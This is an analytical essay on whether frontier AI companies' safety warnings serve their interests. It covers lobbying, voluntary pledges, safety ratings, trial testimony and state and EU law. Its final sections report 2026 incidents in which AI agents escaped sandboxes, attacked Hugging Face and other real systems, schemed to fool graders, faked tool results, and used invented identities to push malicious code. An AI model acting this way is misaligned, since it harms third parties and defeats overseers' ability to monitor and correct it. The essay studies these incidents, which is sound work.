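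Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture" as well. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he said large companies could absorb the fixed costs but the "long tail of small custom models" used inside businesses could not. Whether he is right depends on whom the law covers. Amodei's September essay called for regulating frontier companies, and such a law could spare a business that adapts a small model. Some safety advocates do want to cover small models that anyone can download, and Sacks's objection to a law like that would be fair.

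OpenAI's proposal fits the theory less well. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. A limit stops the leader while its rivals catch up. A company that only wanted to keep rivals out would do better with an expensive licence and no limit, although the proof requirement could also keep rivals out if the leading companies decide what counts as proof.

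The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* adds that American airlines warned for decades that competition would make flying dangerous, yet flying became cheaper and safer after deregulation in 1978. But deregulation lifted controls on fares and routes while leaving the government's safety inspectors in place, so the example suggests that a country can keep strict safety rules without protecting established companies from competition.

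### What the companies have lobbied for

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, came close to a natural test of the capture theory. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted most start-ups. If large companies wanted rules that only they could afford, they had reason to support the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic pressed for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

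The companies have been more supportive of rules they would help to run. In the summer of 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. In July, 25 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed a letter against regulation that would "drive innovation overseas". On 29 September several leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone.

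Amodei has since asked for more. His November proposals would let the government block training or releases, and would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also opposes broad preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. A company looking for the lightest possible regulation would usually want preemption. But asking for regulation carries little risk when Congress is unlikely to pass it, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there was no new law. His lobbying will be better evidence if such a bill comes close to passing.

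This record mostly shows ordinary self-interest, with Anthropic a partial exception. But it fits poorly with the idea that the companies plotted to frighten governments into strict regulation, because three of the largest fought such regulation when it was proposed.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called all of these stories "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

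Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey in which over half of the AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and he names Bengio and Hinton as examples. Hinton is a weaker example than Alexander suggests, since he worked for Google until 2023, but he gave up the job to warn people. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, which could have cost him about $2 million in shares. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, but it doesn't show that they never exploit it.

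Alexander next argues that the executives said the same things before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations could cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

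People with no reason to flatter Amodei support this history. About a decade ago, when there was little to sell, O'Connell spent months listening to the same fears and didn't believe them (*For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, 2026). The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that the claim that the warnings are a corporate stunt is "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades (transcript on openparliament.ca). He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

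However, early sincerity does not rule out later self-interest. Amodei had no company to protect in 2013. He may still believe everything he wrote then and yet think, in 2026, that the policies that suit Anthropic are the wisest. Self-interest can sway people's judgment in this way without their lying, and emails they wrote years earlier won't show whether it has.

Alexander's third reason, that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", is his weakest. Some evidence supports it. Days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, American lawmakers moved to require a switch that would let the government turn AI tools off, which most companies would not want. But the warnings did not frighten investors away from Anthropic's share sale in November, and companies sometimes try foolish schemes.

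### How much a motive matters

*Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* gives the example of Philip Morris, which had about half the American cigarette market and lobbied for a law that banned free samples and billboards, both of which newcomers might have used to win customers. The law may well have protected Philip Morris, but cigarettes do kill people, so a company can benefit from regulation even when the danger is real.

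A speaker's motive matters when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on. Suppose a listener is initially 10% confident that AI is extremely dangerous. A candid company would issue a warning 80% of the time if AI were that dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the listener's confidence to about 47%. A cynical company would issue the warning 80% of the time in either case, so its warning should leave that confidence at 10%.

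A listener who distrusts a company's warning should therefore return to the estimate of the risk they held before hearing it, not to a lower one. The warning would be evidence that AI is safe only if companies warned more often when it is safe than when it is dangerous. Proof that executives exaggerate the danger to win favourable rules would also be new evidence for premise 4.

Readers should discount a statement less when the speaker loses money by making it, as Coxon did when he gave up his unvested shares, or admits something embarrassing, as Hubinger did when he said Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. They should discount reassurance more, since a company almost always gains by calling its product safe.

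The motive behind a claim hardly matters when outsiders can check the claim. In November Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The announcement was excellent advertising, but outsiders could check it. Although outside experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. No such group can check Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction, so his motives and judgement both matter a good deal.

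## Whether the companies keep their safety promises

Outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did, even though they can't see its executives' motives. That comparison is evidence about premise 4, that the public cannot rely on the companies to take care. Premise 5, that nobody outside the companies makes them take care, depends on which laws apply and what officials can do under them.

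### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the next year. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on what models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

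The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each scored at least 60%, so the companies most likely to build AGI mostly scored above average.

The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. The average score was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50%. Some of the zeros matter little, because several of these companies do not mainly develop models.

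A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences against theft. On the other hand, a company that publishes an excellent policy and then ignores it still gets the point. The 53% therefore measures how much the companies have disclosed, and it could understate or overstate what they have done.

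The wording of the commitments makes it harder to judge whether companies have kept them. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released, so a company with weaker models could argue that it had promised very little. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them.

### The AI Safety Index

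A more recent assessment is harsher. For the summer edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six fields, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The highest overall grade was a C+. These are the overall grades and those for the three fields closest to premise 4:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
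| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

An AFP report on NDTV said that all nine companies were failing on existential safety, but the index's table shows six Fs and three grades in the D range, and a D is a poor pass in the American system. The index's summary adds to the confusion by saying that no company "exceeds C-", which is true, but none reached a C- either.

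The existential-safety grade covers a company's strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers found that even the top three companies, which got Ds, had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

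The reviewers found that almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests, and that some developers paid their outside testers. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside tests took place relative to its own use of a model, and it said they finished only after a period of broad internal use. This delay matters more now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

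The institute is not a neutral judge, since it organised the 2023 pause letter and says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers, including Stuart Russell, share the institute's alarm about advanced AI. Two of the 37 indicators reward a company for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute also organised. Both belong to the field on information sharing, so they affect the overall grades but not the existential safety grades.

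Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, because their customers add the safeguards. This objection is partly fair when applied to deployment, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

LeCun would presumably give different grades for existential safety, because he sees little danger to prepare for. But he could check the index's most damaging finding by opening the same documents and seeing whether a particular pledge is still there.

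### Pledges that changed before they became costly

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models come close to a danger threshold.

Anthropic made the most conspicuous change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever other companies did. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending on its competitors. The company no longer expects to pause if it lacks a significant lead. It defends the change with the common argument that stopping alone would leave AI development to less careful companies.

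That may be correct, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original pledge in 2023. Employees may have joined the company partly because of that pledge, and legislators may have thought a law less urgent. The change is evidence that the public can't count on such a pledge, because Anthropic removed it before the pledge had required it to give anything up. It is not evidence of deceit, since Anthropic announced the change openly.

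The other three changes are similar. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind has "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Meta has also retreated. If every company's safeguards depend on its rivals' safeguards, one careless company can release all the others from their promises. xAI may already be such a company, since the reviewers considered its thresholds non-binding in practice.

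In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to the shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. The company released former employees from the agreements within weeks, but only after Vox exposed them. The agreements had discouraged criticism from the people best placed to say whether OpenAI was keeping its safety promises.

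OpenAI's nonprofit structure was also a safety promise, because the founders offered it as the reason to trust them. In December 2024 the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with two state attorneys general. OpenAI's willingness to give up nonprofit control is evidence for premise 4. Public officials helped to stop the change, which is evidence against premise 5.

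### Sworn evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

The May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit over whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose also touched on safety. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said in a deposition that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She said she did not think he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, which relays reporting by The Verge.

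Murati's account concerns an attempt to avoid a safety check, whereas most of the other testimony was about Altman's honesty with colleagues. It is only one person's account, and Altman could have misunderstood the lawyers. Murati also described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 because she feared that the company would fall apart.

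CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reports testimony by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying". He prepared a 52-page document for the board. He said Altman's conduct did not help achieve any grand goal, including safe AGI. He later regretted his part in Altman's dismissal and voted to bring him back. Sutskever and Murati now run competing AI companies, which gives them a reason to criticise OpenAI. But Sutskever also said his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he had much to lose by damaging it.

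Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said the board acted because of a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to its oversight, CBS News reports in *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board was extremely concerned that OpenAI had prepared to release ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence needs more support than Toner's.

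Altman rejected these descriptions, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer put the accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of them, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle who was right. California law gave him three years to claim a breach of charitable trust and two to claim unjust enrichment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win because when Musk learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact.

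Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that OpenAI says its mission hasn't changed and a nonprofit board still runs it. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company, and one point in its favour was the value it had created for the nonprofit.

Several people with different interests described Altman's conduct similarly in sworn testimony, which strengthens the evidence that his board could not fully rely on him. Their testimony provides much less evidence about Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose leaders were not on trial.

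### When the companies held back

The best evidence against premise 4 comes from the autumn of 2026, when two companies slowed down even though it put them at some disadvantage. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

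OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A company that cared only about revenue could have released it with a warning.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, Anthropic's delay is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's pause, which followed a failure.

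There are reasons to be careful with both. Outsiders can't measure what the pauses cost, and Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious leaders when they needed new capital before selling shares to the public. Grande's *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that both chief executives cited their own pauses when they called for regulation on 30 November. Good publicity offsets some of the pauses' cost, though it doesn't make them less real.

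Anthropic's 14-day wait is also less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. He can answer that a law would hold back Anthropic's rivals too. The difference gives a rough idea of how much less caution Anthropic thinks is practical when it acts alone.

In February Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, but in November it slowed down anyway. A company can therefore behave better than its written commitments require, though nothing obliges Anthropic to slow down again.

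The companies have also published embarrassing reports on their own failures, including the attack on Hugging Face, and some of what critics know comes from these reports. But they have not been consistently candid. Australia learned only after a delay of a breach of the online portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. A late report can still inform the public, but the people who run a portal lose time in which they might have limited the damage.

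The promise to admit embedded evaluators may be the most useful, since they could see things that companies leave out of public documents. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the two companies have also discussed a binding agreement to test each other's models. As described in September, the agreement would cover only models already on sale, so it would have missed the unreleased model that led OpenAI to pause. An evaluator inside the company might have seen that model.

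### Do models protect the companies that made them?

Some promises are easier to check because outsiders can test the product. Under OpenAI's published rules, an assistant must never steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out certain viewpoints. Anthropic says it doesn't want its Claude models to favour the company's interests when deciding how to help users. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models nevertheless play down controversies about the companies that made them.

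Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models from those companies to discuss them, using 25 prompts. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was on a five-point scale, without being told which model had written it. Finke and Casper had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

Finke and Casper estimated how much more favorably a company's models treated stories about that company, after adjusting for some models being more favorable about every company and some stories being worse than others. For example, if a company's models score 0.5 points higher than other models on stories about that company, but also 0.3 points higher on stories about other companies, their partiality is 0.2 points.

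They report partiality as a share of the full range, where 0 means none and 1 means that a model is as harsh as possible about other companies and as kind as possible about its own:

| Company | Partiality | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.59 points |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.33 points |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.19 points |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.14 points |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | No significant effect | |

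The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's are small. A user would not notice a slant that slight in one answer, though it could still matter across millions of conversations.

The cause of the slant is unknown. A company might have dishonestly trained its models to protect its reputation, contradicting what it says in public. It might instead have produced the slant through carelessness, for instance by training on documents its own staff wrote. A third possibility is a mild form of misalignment, in which a model developed the slant by itself because protecting its maker also protects the model.

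Finke and Casper found that the newest models of all four companies were the least partial. That could be real progress, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test. The study also had few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba. Still, it checked a promise without relying on what the companies chose to disclose, which neither scoring above could do.

### Which outside checks bind

Premise 5 was closer to the truth in 2023 than it is now. These are the main checks on frontier developers in Europe and the United States:

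| Measure | Does it bind companies? | From when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Duties from August 2025, enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, once in force | In force or due to take effect, as of July 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | No, companies could opt in | Bill introduced in 2025 |
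| White House Accord | No | Signed in September 2026 |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, the area where the companies scored worst on their White House commitments. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company that withdrew a model from Europe could still train a more dangerous one in California.

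SB 53 bears most directly on broken promises, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is about 26 minutes' revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales. A company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore stops a company from secretly ignoring a pledge to pause, but it would still have let Anthropic drop its pledge as it did in February.

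The RAISE Act will require large developers to report serious safety incidents to New York within 72 hours of learning of them, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This should reduce delays in disclosure, though a report to New York won't automatically reach Australian authorities.

The version of SB 813 introduced in 2025 would have let the state license private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Companies might join for that protection, but a reckless one could stay out. The certifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient, the problem Gomez described in bond rating.

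The White House Accord asks the companies that signed it to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. It has no legal force. The companies made their 2023 commitments to a different president on similar terms, and Wang and colleagues wrote that people could verify little about those commitments because nobody monitored them.

Congress may go further. In September, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that OpenAI supported two bipartisan proposals, one in each chamber. The Senate proposal would require safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests to exempt the companies from competition law so they could coordinate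 on safety.

Governments can sometimes act without a new law. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's newest models relied on existing export controls and lasted about two weeks. Taken literally, premise 5 is false, because officials have already stopped a release. The weaker claim that nobody reliably makes the companies take care is still plausible, because the department acted on national security grounds and the American state laws mainly require companies to publish and report.

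### What would settle it

A company's promise is best tested when keeping it conflicts with the company's interests. Suppose a model crosses one of its developer's danger thresholds while a rival is ahead, and the developer holds the model back until outside evaluators agree that the safeguards are ready. If several companies did this more than once, premise 4 would look much weaker. The premise would look stronger if companies raised their thresholds shortly before their models reached them, even if they announced every change.

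Other evidence will come sooner. Once the RAISE Act is in force, officials can compare when a company discovered an incident with when it reported it. Embedded evaluators can show their independence by publishing findings that the company dislikes, and the company can show good faith by acting on those findings and keeping the evaluators. The test for premise 5 is whether a regulator finds a serious violation at a large developer, orders a remedy that takes substantial time or money, and gets the developer to comply.

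## Whether the developers can control the systems they build

A company can be honest and resist pressure from rivals but still fail at safety because it doesn't know what its own systems are doing. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 tested developers' ability to keep track of their systems. They also bear on premise 2, that mishandled AGI could cause human extinction, because a developer that loses track of a fairly weak system may also lose track of a strong one.

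### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks for AI agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools such as a command line. Each task gave an agent software with a known weakness, which it had to use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the most the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have cut it off from the internet and from other agents.

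Some of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its own task was impossible found that it could leave messages in a service that supplied software to all the sandboxes. Other agents saw the messages and answered. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents using the service as a message board and more than 70,000 messages and files sent by 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public.

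Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They could work out the correct flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, so they spent days trying to fool the grader. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks.

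Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents sought access to private records there that might show how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. By the next afternoon agents were running code on the company's servers, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for several of its other systems. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, when OpenAI still didn't know that its agents had attacked anyone.

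### The warnings OpenAI missed

The behaviour had begun two months earlier. OpenAI's technical report traces it to 8 May, when an agent in training had a task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the software service. Within a week other agents were leaving notes for each other on the service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at around that time.

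On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service, and investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board and a different route to the internet.

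Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI, where agents had taken control of parts of the research network. OpenAI linked the two investigations on 20 July, after it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

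Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board. This is strong evidence of incompetence but weak evidence of dishonesty, because most of it comes from a report that OpenAI chose to publish.

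Outsiders know much less about the weeks before 7 July than about the attack. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched ones METR had already published. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response to the incident and how the behaviour arose in training.

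### What the agents knew and wanted

METR examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Earlier reports had suggested that the agents did not understand what they were doing, and Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the models may not have considered their behaviour cheating.

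METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack and were active there during it. More than 90% of them took part. It found one agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out. Others went along with the attack but objected to some actions. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked machine, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. Between three and six agents considered alerting people, but none did.

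METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for answers. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed the first motive and 89 the second, so most apparently had both. Some agents also tried to help the others, and volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. OpenAI thinks this collaboration came from training models to work in teams.

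The agents were trying to pass a test, and breaking into another company looked like a useful step. This required neither hatred of people nor a wish to survive. This real case resembles Russell's hypothetical one, in which a robot disables a person in order to fetch coffee.

The agents also tried to falsify their records. METR found faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments. In their written reasoning, the agents discussed fooling the automated grader and rarely mentioned hiding anything from people. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two organizations are referring to different records.

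The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR's investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people therefore deserves less confidence than the number of messages.

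OpenAI traced the behaviour to its training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI had been rewarding this kind of probing for some time without noticing. When it reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the probing had become more common as training went on.

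### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) groups them into three incidents. In each, Anthropic had asked the model to find a flag in a fictional network and told it there was no internet access. The model in fact had access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

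The three models behaved quite differently:

- **Opus 4.7**, the oldest, was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four that the systems were real. In two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and in none did it stop because the target was real.
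- **Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had written early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- **An internal research model**, the newest, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

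Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That is fair for the research model, which acted on false information from its developer and stopped when it detected the error. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, because a human security tester who noticed that a client had given him the wrong company's address would be expected to stop and tell someone.

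Anthropic suggests that the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It was also judging its own products, though it said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

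In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team stopped everything within an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had been going on for about three days.

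No agent escaped from a sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and never told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it look as if the agents could only solve the task by breaking the rules. But that can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

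AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The agent edited its earlier messages, which suggests that it expected people to object, but a model that thought it was role-playing in a simulation might do the same.

### Faulty set-up and misalignment

Every one of these cases involved both human mistakes and misalignment in the broad sense, which includes any action that the developers did not intend. So it is more useful to ask whether the system carried on once it had good reason to know that it was attacking somebody real. A faulty set-up can explain how a system got out, but not why it continued after that.

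| Incident | What people got wrong | What the system made of its target | Who investigated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Impossible tasks and a sandbox with ways out | Often knew it was outside the task, and nearly always carried on | OpenAI; METR and Redwood |
| Opus 4.7 | Internet left on by mistake | Recognised it as real and carried on | Anthropic, with Irregular |
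| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Internet left on by mistake | Suspected it was real, then decided it wasn't | Anthropic, with Irregular |
| Anthropic's research model | Internet left on by mistake | Recognised it as real and stopped | Anthropic, with Irregular |
| AISI's runs | Internet left on by choice, and some misleading prompts | Unclear | AISI |

The first two rows are the best evidence of misalignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

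Before these cases, METR had collected 44 examples of agents that defied what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. AISI describes another hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing system.

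### Reasons for reassurance

All these incidents ended, and nobody reported lasting large-scale damage, but the developers did little to contain them. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents, the software library's own security systems removed Mythos 5's package, and a volunteer maintainer rejected the malicious code in AISI's case. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed that a model had broken in.

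OpenAI had switched off its safeguards for the original ExploitGym tests. Its strongest evidence comes from repeating the tests with the instructions and software its customers use, which made attacks on outside infrastructure rarer, in the best case by a factor of 100 or more. This suggests that fairly simple instructions can restrain the behaviour. But the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave 7 attackers out of 700, and a single agent started the message board.

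Developers rate the risk from misalignment as low in the system cards they publish with new models, but they are judging their own products. System cards also usually accompany releases, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

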